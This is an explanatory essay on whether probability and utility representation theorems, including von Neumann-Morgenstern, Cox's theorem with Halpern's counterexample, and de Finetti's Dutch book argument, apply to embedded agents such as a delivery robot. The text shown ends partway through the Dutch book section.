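# Do the representation theorems for probability and utility apply to embedded agents?

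## What the theorems claim and what makes an agent embedded

Decision theory is the study of rational choice, and formal epistemology is the mathematical study of rational belief. Both commonly describe a rational agent with a probability function, which gives the strength of each belief as a number, and a utility function, which gives how much the agent values each possible outcome. The agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

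Nobody observes an agent's probabilities and utilities directly. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have therefore looked for reasons to think that a rational agent must have them, or must at least choose as if it did. The best-known reasons are representation theorems. A representation theorem is a proof that a probability function, a utility function or both can describe any preferences or beliefs that meet certain axioms. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) describe these theorems as equivalences between statements about preference ("she prefers tea to coffee") and statements about numbers ("tea has the higher utility").

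Most of this work treats the agent as if it were separate from the things it reasons about. People, animals and robots, however, are embedded agents. An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it reasons about. It is smaller than that world, and other things in the world can predict, copy and change it. Whether the theorems apply to such an agent depends on whether it can satisfy their axioms.

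### From a ranking to numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Her preference relation is the set of all her comparisons of the form "this option is at least as good as that one". It is complete if she can compare every pair of options. It is transitive if, whenever B is at least as good as A and C is at least as good as B, C is also at least as good as A. For a finite set of options, a relation with both properties can always be represented by numbers, with higher numbers for better options. Here, Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could be assigned 0, 1 and 2, or 0, 1 and 100.

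Numbers that can be changed this freely represent only the order of the options, so their averages are meaningless. Suppose four options have utilities 0, 2, 4 and 5. An even chance of the options at 2 and 4 averages 3, which is higher than the 2.5 from an even chance of the options at 0 and 5. Raising the top utility from 5 to 10 keeps the four options in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble now ranks higher.

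To measure how far apart the options are, we can offer the traveller a lottery between Cardiff, her best holiday, and Amsterdam, her worst, and ask what chance of Cardiff would make the lottery exactly as good as Bangkok. If she answers 3/4, and we give Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1, then Bangkok has utility 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. If she had answered 1/10, Bangkok would be barely better than Amsterdam. We can choose the end points freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok has utility 4, which is again three quarters of the way up.

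This procedure takes for granted that the traveller values a lottery at its expected utility. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 which preferences justify that step. Their theorem concerns preferences among lotteries, and besides completeness and transitivity it has two axioms:

- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
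- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a lottery between B and any third option C is at least as good as the lottery that offers A in place of B at the same odds.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, EU = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …, where p₁ is the probability of outcome O₁, and so on. The probabilities are given in advance, as they are in roulette. Later theorems, such as Savage's, derive both the probabilities and the utilities from the agent's preferences.

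A representation theorem has two parts, and *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), a machine-checked version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern proof, states them as separate theorems. The existence part guarantees at least one suitable utility function. The uniqueness part limits how much any two suitable functions can differ, which in this case is only in their zero point and unit. If Paris has utility 1, a remote village 0 and Rome 0.7, the 0.7 gives only Rome's position between the other two. It can't be used to compare people, since one traveller may love the top option while another with the same ranking thinks it merely the least bad.

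Uniqueness matters even more for beliefs. If two different probability functions fit an agent's preferences equally well, the preferences don't determine how confident the agent is. *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Meacham and Weisberg 2011) describes the typical theorem as one in which the constraints on preference fix a single probability function and a utility function that is unique except for its zero point and unit.

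Each theorem shows only that the agent "can be represented as" maximizing expected utility. Even if the representation is unique, it doesn't follow that the agent has the beliefs and values the representation assigns to it. Meacham and Weisberg compare this to a bank machine, which one can represent as a tireless human teller although there is no teller inside.

### Credences and the probability axioms

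A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8 in that proposition. The propositions an agent has credences in normally form a Boolean algebra, a collection closed under "and", "or" and "not". An agent whose algebra contains "it will rain" and "the bus will be late" therefore also needs a credence in "it will rain and the bus will not be late", and in every other combination of the two.

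The axioms for probability go back to the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov's book of 1933. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives them in the following form, here with credences as the probabilities:

1. No proposition has a credence below 0.
2. A proposition that is true in every possibility has credence 1.
3. If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their separate credences.

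For a fair die, the third axiom gives "the number is even" a credence of 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/2. Probabilism is the thesis that rational credences obey these axioms. An agent with credence 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation violates the axioms, because the two credences must add up to 1.

Probabilism's second axiom requires an agent to be fully confident in every logical truth, however long its proof, because a logical truth holds in every possibility. The standard version of probabilism also requires the agent to have a credence in every proposition of the algebra. Some philosophers defend a weaker version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, which allows gaps in an agent's credences as long as the agent could fill them without breaking the axioms.

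With credences in hand, an agent can calculate expected utilities where no roulette wheel supplies the odds. The philosopher Patrick Suppes (1956), in *The Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision-Making*, described a bread distributor who must place his order the evening before delivery, and whose customers buy less when it rains. If his utility is simply his profit in dollars, his best order depends on his credence in rain:

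| Order | Profit if it rains | Profit if it is dry | Expected profit, credence in rain 0.5 | Credence 0.58 | Credence 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 loaves | 21.00 | 21.00 | 21.00 | 21.00 | 21.00 |
| 800 loaves | 19.00 | 24.00 | 21.50 | 21.10 | 20.50 |
| 900 loaves | 17.00 | 26.50 | 21.75 | 20.99 | 19.85 |

The middle order is a hedge, and it is best only for credences between about 0.56 and 0.6. A representation theorem reverses this calculation, starting from the distributor's preferences and recovering the credences and utilities that would produce them.

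### Two kinds of axiom

The distributor has only three orders to choose from, which is too few for the theory. One of Suppes's axioms requires that for any two decisions there is a third whose consequence, whatever the weather, is exactly halfway in value between theirs. Together with some of the other axioms, this implies that there are infinitely many decisions if the distributor has even one strict preference. Suppes was reluctant to call the distributor irrational for having too few options, and preferred to conclude that the theory does not apply to his situation.

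A rationality axiom, such as transitivity, is one that its defenders regard as a demand on any rational agent. A structural axiom makes the set of options or propositions rich enough for the proof to go through. Suppes (1960), in *Some Open Problems in the Foundations of Subjective Probability*, proposed a test for telling them apart: if a pure rationality axiom holds for some set of options, it also holds for every subset. Transitivity passes, since removing options cannot create a cycle. Savage's main structural axiom requires that the agent be able to divide the possible states of the world into events with as small a probability as it likes. This axiom fails the test because it requires infinitely many states.

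Suppes admitted that the sorting is not always clean. Completeness passes his test, yet many philosophers deny that rationality requires an opinion on every pair of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing between teaching two more people to read and enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty. Under a common compromise, due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, an agent may leave such comparisons open as long as it could complete its preferences without violating the other requirements.

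If an embedded agent violates a rationality axiom, either the agent has made a mistake or the defence of the axiom is wrong. If the agent's situation violates a structural axiom, the violation is not a mistake, but the theorem no longer supports any conclusion about the agent.

### An agent inside its world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain embeddedness with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. For him the game is a function that takes button presses and returns pictures, and he looks for the presses with the best results. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner, is the same kind of agent; Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness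 Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a "Cartesian dualist". Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. Because her environment contains her, she has no function to give inputs to, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything else in it.

A delivery robot in an office building is in Emmy's position. It runs on a battery and follows a program stored in its memory. The program keeps a model of the building, which has to include the lifts, the doors, the charging point, the battery and the program itself, since all of them affect whether the parcels arrive. Four features set the robot apart from Alexei.

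An embedded agent's choices are events in its world. When the robot takes the long corridor, its motors drain the battery, so whether the battery lasts until evening depends partly on the route. The robot could also try to work out from its own program which route it will choose, treating its choice as one more fact about the building. Demski and Garrabrant write that Alexei can poke the universe and see what happens, whereas "Emmy is the universe poking itself". They ask what it means for Emmy to choose an action that is better than the rest if she takes only one in the end.

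The robot's beliefs are also part of the building, and they can affect the things they are about. Suppose the robot switches to a low-power mode whenever its credence that the battery will last until six o'clock falls below 0.5, and that the battery does last in this mode. At 0.5 or above, the robot carries on at full speed and the battery is flat by five. The battery therefore lasts only if the robot thinks it probably won't. A belief can also act through other agents. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, point out that an agent's neighbours form beliefs about it in order to predict its behaviour, so the agent cannot model them accurately without including itself in the model.

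An embedded agent's memory and computing time are limited, and better hardware would not remove the limits. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) treat an agent as an automaton running inside a larger computation. One of their examples is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell changes according to its eight neighbours. An agent there would be a finite patch of the grid. They prove that the size of the agent's internal state space, which is always finite, limits the patterns of input and output it can produce. Even if the robot's model covers only 300 yes-or-no facts, it distinguishes 2³⁰⁰ possibilities, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No memory could hold a separate credence for each, so the robot has to rely on shortcuts,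 such as treating some facts as independent of others. A complete model would also have to include the memory that holds it, and every calculation about the battery uses some of the battery's charge.

Finally, others can predict, copy or alter the robot. A technician with the program and the day's log can run the program in advance to see what the robot will do. The manufacturer can install the same program in fifty machines. Meulemans and colleagues discuss the extreme case, the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which two identical agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Classical game theory recommends defection, but an agent will cooperate if it treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose. An overnight update, or a change that the robot makes to its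 own program, may also leave it with different credences and utilities.

These features often occur together, but an agent can have some without the others. The automaton that Lewandowski and colleagues describe has strictly limited capacity, yet under a condition on its inputs it interacts with its surroundings across a clean boundary, much as Alexei does. The most idealised agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe predict their own actions as part of the universe but have no comparable limit on their computing. A theorem may therefore still apply when an agent has one of these features but fail when it has another.

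### Where each derivation starts

Cox's theorem, as summarised in *On expected utility, part 4* (Carlsmith 2022), starts from rules for how the plausibility of a compound claim depends on that of its parts, and shows that the resulting plausibilities can be rescaled into probabilities. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti started from the prices at which an agent will buy and sell bets. He showed that prices which break the probability axioms expose the agent to a Dutch book, a set of bets that it finds acceptable one by one but that together lose whatever happens. The statistician Leonard Savage derived a unique probability function and a utility function from preferences among acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every state of the world. Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker derived a probability function and a measure of desirability from preferences among propositions, though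 those preferences do not generally determine a unique pair. Money-pump arguments assume that an agent will trade according to its preferences, and aim to establish individual axioms, such as transitivity, by showing that an agent who violates them can trade its way to a loss. Accuracy arguments, which the philosopher James Joyce introduced in their modern form in 1998, start from a measure of how far credences are from the truth. They arrive at probabilism because, for any credences that break the probability axioms, there are others that are closer to the truth in every possible case.

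## Cox's derivation of probability from rules of plausible reasoning

The physicist Richard Cox derived the rules of probability without mentioning bets, preferences or frequencies. He published the argument in a 1946 article and developed it in *The Algebra of Probable Inference* (1961). The argument starts from the plausibility of a proposition on given evidence, a number that rises with the assent the evidence justifies. Cox did not assume that this number lies between 0 and 1, or that plausibilities are additive. He compared choosing a scale to choosing how to measure the steepness of a staircase, either as an angle or as the height of a step divided by its width. He wanted rules that hold on every scale, and he used only two, together with Boolean algebra and some smoothness assumptions.

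### Two rules for plausibility

Write Bel(A | X) for the plausibility of A on evidence X. Cox's rules are:

- Negation: Bel(not-A | X) = S(Bel(A | X)), for some function S.
- Conjunction: Bel(A and B | X) = F(Bel(B | A and X), Bel(A | X)), for some function F.

Ordinary probabilities satisfy both rules, with S(x) = 1 − x and F(x, y) = xy. The rules require only that some S and some F exist.

The negation rule reflects the fact that an argument for a claim is also an argument against its denial. For the conjunction rule, Cox gave the example of the medieval traveller Sir John Maundeville, who wrote that Noah's Ark is visible on Mount Ararat on a clear day. To believe him, we must think it plausible that he wrote from memory and did not make the story up, that his memory was sound if he did write from it, and that he or his informants really saw the Ark if both of those are true. The plausibilities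 of these steps, each given the steps before it, determine the plausibility of the whole story.

According to Cox's theorem, any Bel obeying these rules is isomorphic to a probability function, meaning that a one-to-one rescaling can convert it into a probability function. For example, an agent that reported the square of each probability would satisfy the rules. It would give 0.64 to a proposition with probability 0.8 and 0.04 to its negation, and taking square roots would recover 0.8 and 0.2.

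### From nested sets to the product and sum rules

Each proposition corresponds to the set of possibilities in which it is true. Let U₁ be the set of possibilities that our evidence about Maundeville leaves open. Let U₂ be those in which he wrote from recollection, U₃ those in which his memory was also sound, and U₄ those in which someone had also seen the Ark. Each set contains the next. Let x = Bel(U₄ | U₃), y = Bel(U₃ | U₂) and z = Bel(U₂ | U₁).

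The conjunction rule gives two routes to Bel(U₄ | U₁). We can combine y and z into Bel(U₃ | U₁) = F(y, z) and then bring in x, which gives F(x, F(y, z)). Or we can combine x and y into Bel(U₄ | U₂) = F(x, y) and then bring in z, which gives F(F(x, y), z). Both are the plausibility of the same story on the same evidence, so

F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).

A function with this property is associative, as addition and multiplication are.

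The next step uses calculus. Cox assumed that F is differentiable and differentiated both sides of the equation. After eliminating a common factor, he found that the ratio of F's two partial derivatives must have the form aH(u)/H(v), where a is a constant and H a function of one variable. Integrating, he obtained

C · w(F(x, y)) = w(x) · w(y),

where w is a function of one variable and C a constant. If we rescale every plausibility with w, F therefore becomes multiplication. Applying the equation to "A and A" shows that C is the rescaled value of certainty, which we can set to 1. Writing p for the rescaled plausibility, we have the product rule: p(A and B | X) = p(A | X) × p(B | A and X).

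It remains to find S on the new scale. Negating a proposition twice gives it back, so S(S(x)) = x. A stronger condition comes from pairs in which one proposition implies the other. Let A be "the parcel arrives by noon", with plausibility x, and B "the parcel arrives by six", with plausibility y. We can work out the plausibility that the parcel arrives between noon and six by starting from B and ruling out A, or by starting from not-A and adding B. Equating the two results gives

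y · S(x/y) = S(x) · S(S(y)/S(x)).

Cox solved an equivalent equation and found that xʳ + S(x)ʳ = 1 for some number r. The product rule still holds if every plausibility is raised to the same power, so we may call the r-th power the probability. The probabilities of A and not-A then add to 1. The rule for "or" follows by Boolean algebra: p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B). If A and B cannot both be true, the last term is zero and the rule becomes the third probability axiom.

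### Where the proof breaks

The two rules are not enough without the assumptions about smoothness. In 1990 the computer scientists Didier Dubois and Henri Prade described a Bel on a finite domain that obeys both rules, with S(x) = 1 − x and F(x, y) equal to the smaller of x and y, but is not isomorphic to a probability function. A scale with three grades shows how this can happen. A proposition receives 1 if the evidence proves it, 0 if the evidence refutes it, and 1/2 otherwise. If a proposition receives 1/2, so does its negation, and the grade of a conjunction is always the smaller of the two grades that F combines. Suppose the evidence shows only that exactly one of three suspects is guilty. "Ann did it", "Bob did it" and "Ann or Bob did it" all receive 1/2, so any rescaling gives them the same probability. The probability of "Ann or Bob did it" must equal the sum of the other two, so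 all three probabilities are 0. The proposition that the third suspect did it also receives 1/2 and therefore has probability 0, but the probabilities for the three suspects must add up to 1.

Cox's assumptions exclude this case, because the minimum function has a kink wherever x = y. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern found a case that they do not exclude. He first presented it in 1996, and Halpern (1999), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, sets it out in full. The domain has twelve points in four groups of three, and each point has a weight:

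| Group | Weights of its points | First point, given the first two | First two, given all three | First point, given all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 (× 10⁴) | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 8 (× 10⁸) | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 14 (× 10¹⁸) | 3/5 | 5/19 | 3/19, changed to (3 − δ)/19 |

The fractions come from an ordinary probability distribution, in which a point's probability is its share of the total weight. Halpern alters the weights only when the evidence leaves all three points of group 4 open. He then shifts a tiny amount, δ × 10¹⁸, from the group's first point to its second. Their combined weight stays the same, so only the last entry in the table changes.

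By the conjunction rule, applying F to the entries in the third and fourth columns of any row must give the entry in the fifth. Let x = 3/5, y = 5/11 and z = 11/19. Group 2 gives F(y, z) = 5/19, and group 4 gives F(x, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19, so F(x, F(y, z)) = (3 − δ)/19. Group 1 gives F(x, y) = 3/11, and group 3 gives F(3/11, z) = 3/19, so F(F(x, y), z) = 3/19. The two results differ, so F is not associative. If a one-to-one rescaling into probabilities existed, F would be associative, so there is no such rescaling.

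The conjunction rule still holds throughout the domain. Cox's argument about nested sets applies only to triples of numbers that occur along some chain of four nested sets. The numbers 3/5 and 5/11 occur in succession in group 1, and 5/11 and 11/19 in group 2, but no chain contains all three. A finite domain has finitely many chains, so the argument fixes F at finitely many places and leaves it free elsewhere. Halpern shows that the gaps can be filled so that F is infinitely differentiable, and strictly increasing wherever both its arguments are positive.

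Halpern's plausibilities obey all three probability axioms on any fixed evidence, but plausibilities on different evidence are not related to each other as probabilities should be. In *The Cox Theorem Unknowns and Plausible Value*, the mathematician Maurice Dupré and the physicist Frank Tipler therefore describe the example as two slightly different probability distributions joined in an unnatural way. But Cox's two rules don't forbid joining them.

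Accounts of the theorem often omit this difficulty. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) lists three assumptions: degrees of belief are real numbers, they agree with classical logic where there is no uncertainty, and equivalent lines of reasoning give identical results. From these it concludes that the probability calculus is the only consistent extension of logic to partial truths, even though Halpern's function satisfies all three assumptions.

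### What it takes to repair the theorem

The mathematician Jeff Paris gave a rigorous proof in 1994 by adding a density assumption. It requires that, for any three numbers between 0 and 1 and any margin of error, the domain contain four nested sets whose successive conditional plausibilities match the numbers to within that margin. F is associative on the triples of plausibilities that occur in the domain, and since Paris also assumes that F is continuous, density makes it associative everywhere.

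No finite domain is dense in this sense. A roll of two fair dice has 36 outcomes, so no plausibility lies strictly between 0 and 1/36. Terenin and Draper (2015) complain in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* that most correct proofs therefore fail to cover a roll of two dice. Van Horn (2003) defends density in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, a guide to the theorem's assumptions. Van Horn argues that a general logic of plausible reasoning should at least be able to handle three unrelated propositions with arbitrary plausibilities.

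A different repair is to assume that F is associative for all numbers, whether or not they occur as plausibilities. Halpern had written that nobody who proved a version of the theorem, including Cox, seemed aware that this assumption was needed. Snow (1998) replied in *On the Correctness and Reasonableness of Cox's Theorem for Finite Domains* that Cox had made the assumption, so the counterexample did not apply to his theorem. In a mailing-list message, *Cox's Theorem* (1999), Snow located the assumption on page 6 of the 1946 article, just after the associativity equation.

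Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, conceded the historical point and called his own statement a "glaring inaccuracy", but he thought the correction made Cox's position worse. An associative F with continuous second derivatives is already multiplication up to a change of scale, regardless of the conjunction rule, so the assumption contains much of the conclusion. The assumption also seems insufficient, because the equation about the parcel must hold for all x and y, including values that no belief takes. Halpern found no discussion of this requirement by anyone except Paris. He could find only one reason why a rational agent should care how F and S treat numbers it never uses, which is that the equations provably hold for some of the numbers it does use.

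Snow is right that the conclusion follows from what Cox assumed in 1946, but those assumptions go well beyond the two rules, as Halpern points out. The dispute is therefore about how reasonable the assumptions are.

Halpern also describes two ways to keep density while starting from a finite domain. One is to add irrelevant propositions, such as the results of repeated tosses of a fair coin. If the agent's plausibilities extend to the larger domain and satisfy Paris's assumptions there, they are isomorphic to probabilities in the original domain too. The other is to require the same F and the same S for a whole family of domains. Each domain may be finite, but the family must contain infinitely many of them, so that together they supply the nested sets needed for density. The second approach fits the view of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who based his account of probability as extended logic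 on Cox's theorem. In his account, a plausibility of 1/2 should mean the same thing whether the subject is dice or diseases.

Other authors replace density with conditions they find more natural. Terenin and Draper require that a system of plausibilities remain consistent when we imagine the same event happening again, so that a theory of two dice must extend to two rolls of two dice. They also impose a continuity condition on plausibility itself. Dupré and Tipler treat a plausibility as a point on a line between known falsehood and known truth, and require that the rules not depend on which numbers are assigned to the two ends. It follows that F(x, y) = x · F(1, y), and since F(1, y) = y, F is multiplication. Their proof needs neither continuity nor density, but the result follows almost entirely from the new axiom, whereas Cox hoped to derive it from his two rules.

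### Van Horn's theorem

Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, drops both of Cox's rules and starts again from the features of ordinary logic. The theorem concerns the plausibility of a formula A, the query, given a formula X, the premise. It has four requirements:

1. Replacing the premise, or the query, with a logically equivalent formula makes no difference. For the query, equivalence given the premise is enough.
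2. Defining a new symbol makes no difference to propositions that do not mention it.
3. Adding irrelevant information to the premise makes no difference. Information is irrelevant if it is consistent and shares no symbols with the query or the original premise.
4. If the premise shows that A implies B but not that B implies A, then A is strictly less plausible than B.

If the premise is "a or b" and the query is "a", three of the four ways to assign true or false to the two symbols make the premise true: both true, only a true, and only b true. The second requirement lets us define a new symbol for each of these cases, t₁, t₂ and t₃. The query is then equivalent to "t₁ or t₂", and the premise is equivalent to "exactly one of t₁, t₂ and t₃ is true", together with definitions of a and b in terms of the new symbols. The second requirement also lets us drop those definitions. The symbols a and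 b no longer appear, and the plausibility depends only on the number of cases that satisfy the premise, which is 3, and the number of those that also satisfy the query, which is 2.

The same procedure works for every query and premise. The third requirement makes the plausibility depend only on the ratio of the two counts. For example, adding an irrelevant statement with five equally compatible cases changes the counts from 3 and 2 to 15 and 10, but must leave the plausibility unchanged. The fourth requirement ensures that a larger ratio has a higher plausibility, so plausibilities correspond one to one with the rational numbers from 0 to 1. The plausibility of "a" given "a or b" corresponds to 2/3. The product and sum rules follow by counting cases.

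Van Horn's theorem does not assume density, continuity or even that plausibilities are numbers. It proves, rather than assumes, that every two plausibilities are comparable. The three-grade scale of proved, refuted and open meets the first three requirements but not the fourth, which rules out every finite scale. If each of a thousand propositions implies the next but not the reverse, they need a thousand different grades.

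The theorem replaces Cox's technical conditions with the assumptions that the supply of symbols is unlimited and that a single plausibility function covers every subject. The premise must include everything the agent knows, expressed as a formula. Halpern's example does not apply under these assumptions because it assumes a separate plausibility function for each domain. However, this answers Halpern only if we accept that rational agents must share one universal function, which is a much stronger requirement than either of Cox's rules.

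It determines every probability, giving equal weight to each case that the premise allows. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had rejected this assignment because it makes learning from experience impossible. Under it, the next raven is black with probability 1/2, however many earlier ravens have turned out black. Van Horn replies that someone who expects the next raven to be black has further information, for example that some unknown fraction of ravens is black, and should include it in the premise. He shows how to write such information as a formula, to any desired accuracy, by adding symbols for the unknown fraction and for hidden states of each raven.

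A reader of Van Horn's online summary, *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, objected that the fourth requirement gives every logically possible world a probability above zero. The reply was that an agent has no basis for assigning zero to a world that its information does not rule out. This is reasonable if all information takes the form of formulas. Van Horn leaves open whether it does, or whether some background knowledge consists only of tendencies for things to occur together.

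### Cox's assumptions inside the world

Cox's two rules pass the test that Suppes proposed for rationality axioms, because they still hold when we remove propositions from the domain. Density fails the test, because a finite part of a dense domain is never dense. Density is therefore a structural axiom, which an agent can fail to satisfy without making a mistake.

The delivery robot of the previous section cannot satisfy this condition. If its memory stores each credence in one of 256 grades, it cannot give a different credence to each of the 300 propositions "the battery is flat by one minute past noon", "by two minutes past noon" and so on, although each implies the next. Rounding also breaks the conjunction rule, because the result depends on which credences the robot combines first. Suppose that the robot rounds to two decimal places and gives 0.11 to the lift being free, 0.7 to the corridor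 beyond being clear if the lift is free, and 0.7 to the recipient being at the desk if both are true. Its credence that all three are true is 0.05 if it multiplies the last two numbers first, which gives 0.49, but 0.06 if it multiplies the first two first, which gives 0.08 after rounding.

More memory would make such errors smaller, but Halpern points out that every version of Cox's theorem he knows of excludes a notion of belief with finitely many grades. The density assumption and Van Horn's theorem both allow countably many grades, such as the fractions, but neither allows a fixed upper limit on their number. Embedded agents would need an approximate theorem, which would show that beliefs that nearly obey the rules are nearly probabilistic. Halpern made a related conjecture, that every function satisfying Cox's assumptions is in some sense close to a rescaled probability function, but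 he did not settle what "close" should mean.

Adding coin tosses does not require the robot to store the larger domain, which would double in size with every toss. The theorem requires only that a suitable extension of the robot's beliefs exists, and a finite table of credences can have one. But the coins then matter only if the robot should be able to form beliefs about them. Halpern's function has no suitable extension, yet an agent that held those plausibilities and never considered a coin would meet no contradiction in its own domain. Van Horn calls it artificial to forbid new symbols, since ordinary logic always allows them, but finite memory physically limits how many symbols an agent can use. The argument for adding coins is more convincing as a standard for a method of reasoning, such as a program that the manufacturer may install in any building, than as a standard for one robot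 with a fixed list of propositions. The same is true of requiring the same F and S across a family of domains.

Comparability is a separate problem. If plausibilities are real numbers, then of any two propositions, either one is more plausible or they are equally plausible. Van Horn describes rival theories that reject this and use two numbers for each proposition, one for the support it has and one for the support its negation has. The statistician Glenn Shafer defended such a theory with an example about whether there is life around the star Sirius. Someone who knows nothing about it and divides the possibilities into "life" and "no life" might give each 1/2. If she divides them into "life", "planets but no life" and "no planets", she might give life 1/3. Van Horn answers that the longer list contains information, namely that life requires planets, so the two numbers belong to different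 states of knowledge. An embedded agent always works with some coarse list. If Van Horn is right, its credences are correct relative to that list, but Cox's rules don't determine which list to use. Van Horn also argues for single numbers on practical grounds, because they are simpler and allow the agent to maximize expected utility. That is a good reason to build an agent with comparable beliefs, but it doesn't show that an agent without them is irrational.

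Finally, Cox treats plausibility as determined by the proposition and the evidence. Van Horn compares the plausibility function to a pure function in a programming language, whose output depends only on its inputs. For an embedded agent, the output can also change the facts. The robot whose battery lasts only if its credence in "the battery will last" is below 0.5 can obey both of Cox's rules with credences of 0.4 in that proposition and 0.6 in its negation, or of 0.9 and 0.1. This doesn't affect the theorem's mathematics, but the proposition is true if the robot's credence in it is 0.4 and false if it is 0.9. The evidence about the battery and the program therefore doesn't determine how plausible the proposition is until the robot has settled on a credence. Cox's rules relate the robot's credences to one another on the assumption that forming them doesn't change the facts.

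## De Finetti's betting argument

Cox's theorem concerns only an agent's reasoning, not its actions. De Finetti's Dutch book argument, which he published in 1937, ties credences to action by identifying an agent's credence in a proposition with the price at which it will bet on it. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had mentioned the danger of Dutch books in passing in 1926.

### The game and the theorem

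A ticket on a proposition A pays 1 if A is true and nothing if A is false. The agent posts a price for the ticket. A bookie then decides how many tickets to buy or sell, and the agent must trade at its posted price.

Suppose the agent posts a price of 0.4 for A and 0.5 for not-A. The bookie buys one ticket of each kind, so the agent receives 0.9. Exactly one of the tickets wins, so the agent pays out 1 and loses 0.1 whether or not A is true. With a thousand tickets of each kind, it loses 100. If the prices were 0.6 and 0.5, the bookie would sell the agent both tickets instead, collecting 1.1 and paying out 1.

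Hájek proves the general theorem in *Dutch Book Arguments* by taking the axioms one at a time. An agent that sets a negative price on a ticket will pay someone to take it, even though the ticket can never cost its holder anything. An agent that prices a logical truth below 1 will sell a ticket that is certain to pay 1 for less than 1, and an agent that prices it above 1 will buy that ticket for more than 1.

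For additivity, let A and B be propositions that cannot both be true. Let their prices be p and q, and let r be the price of "A or B". If r is greater than p + q, the bookie sells the agent the ticket on "A or B" and buys the separate tickets on A and B. The agent then loses r − (p + q) whatever happens, because the payoffs cancel. If A or B is true, the agent collects 1 on the ticket it holds and pays 1 on one of the tickets it sold. If neither is true, no ticket pays. If r is less than p + q, the bookie makes the opposite trades. The agent therefore avoids a sure loss only if r = p + q.

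De Finetti treated conditional credences in the same way. A conditional ticket on A given B pays 1 if both are true and nothing if only B is true, and the seller refunds the price if B is false. To avoid a Dutch book, the agent's price for this ticket must equal the agent's price for a ticket on "A and B" divided by the agent's price for a ticket on B.

As Hájek points out, the theorem alone gives no reason to obey the axioms, because agents that obey them might be exploitable too. John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman independently ruled this out in 1955 by proving the converse: if an agent's prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Each ticket's expected value under the agent's own probabilities equals its price, so any finite set of bets has an expected gain of zero. A set that lost in every possibility would have a negative expected gain.

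### What the argument assumes

An agent can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bookie. It might even profit from its mistake. If someone sold the agent in the example both tickets at 0.4 and 0.5, it would be sure to gain 0.1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* reports Hájek's answer to this last point, which is to assume that agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. An agent with prices of 0.5 and 0.5 would then buy the same tickets and make the same gain, so an agent doesn't need to break the axioms to get it.

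Ramsey and de Finetti both regarded the real fault as a kind of inconsistency. A pair of tickets on A and not-A is worth exactly 1, yet the agent parts with it for 0.9. On this reading the bookie only makes the fault visible, and it doesn't matter whether he exists. Even so, the argument needs several assumptions about the bets:

- The agent values money linearly. Someone who needs 1 for the bus home may reasonably pay a high price for a small chance of getting it.
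- The agent values a set of bets at the sum of their separate values. Hájek gives the example of a man who is confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, but whose wife hates him betting on politics. Placing the first bet makes the second less attractive.
- The bookie has no information that the agent lacks. A bookie who has seen how a coin landed can beat anyone. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, argue that he should also share the agent's cognitive limits, which rules out a bookie who knows more logic.
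- The prices do not affect the events.
- The agent places each bet once, whatever the outcome.

We could avoid the bus fare problem by setting the prizes in utility. But utility is usually defined through a representation theorem, which, as Hájek notes, would already supply an argument for probabilism. The bus fare problem also arises for agents that aren't embedded. Being embedded matters for the assumptions about what the bookie knows, what the prices affect and how often the agent bets.

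### When the price settles the bet

Let A be true exactly when the agent's price for the ticket on A is at most 1/2. If the agent posts a price q above 1/2, A is false. The bookie sells the agent the ticket, which pays nothing, so the agent loses q. If q is at most 1/2, A is true. The bookie buys the ticket from the agent, who receives q, pays out 1, and so loses 1 − q. The agent loses at least 1/2 at every price.

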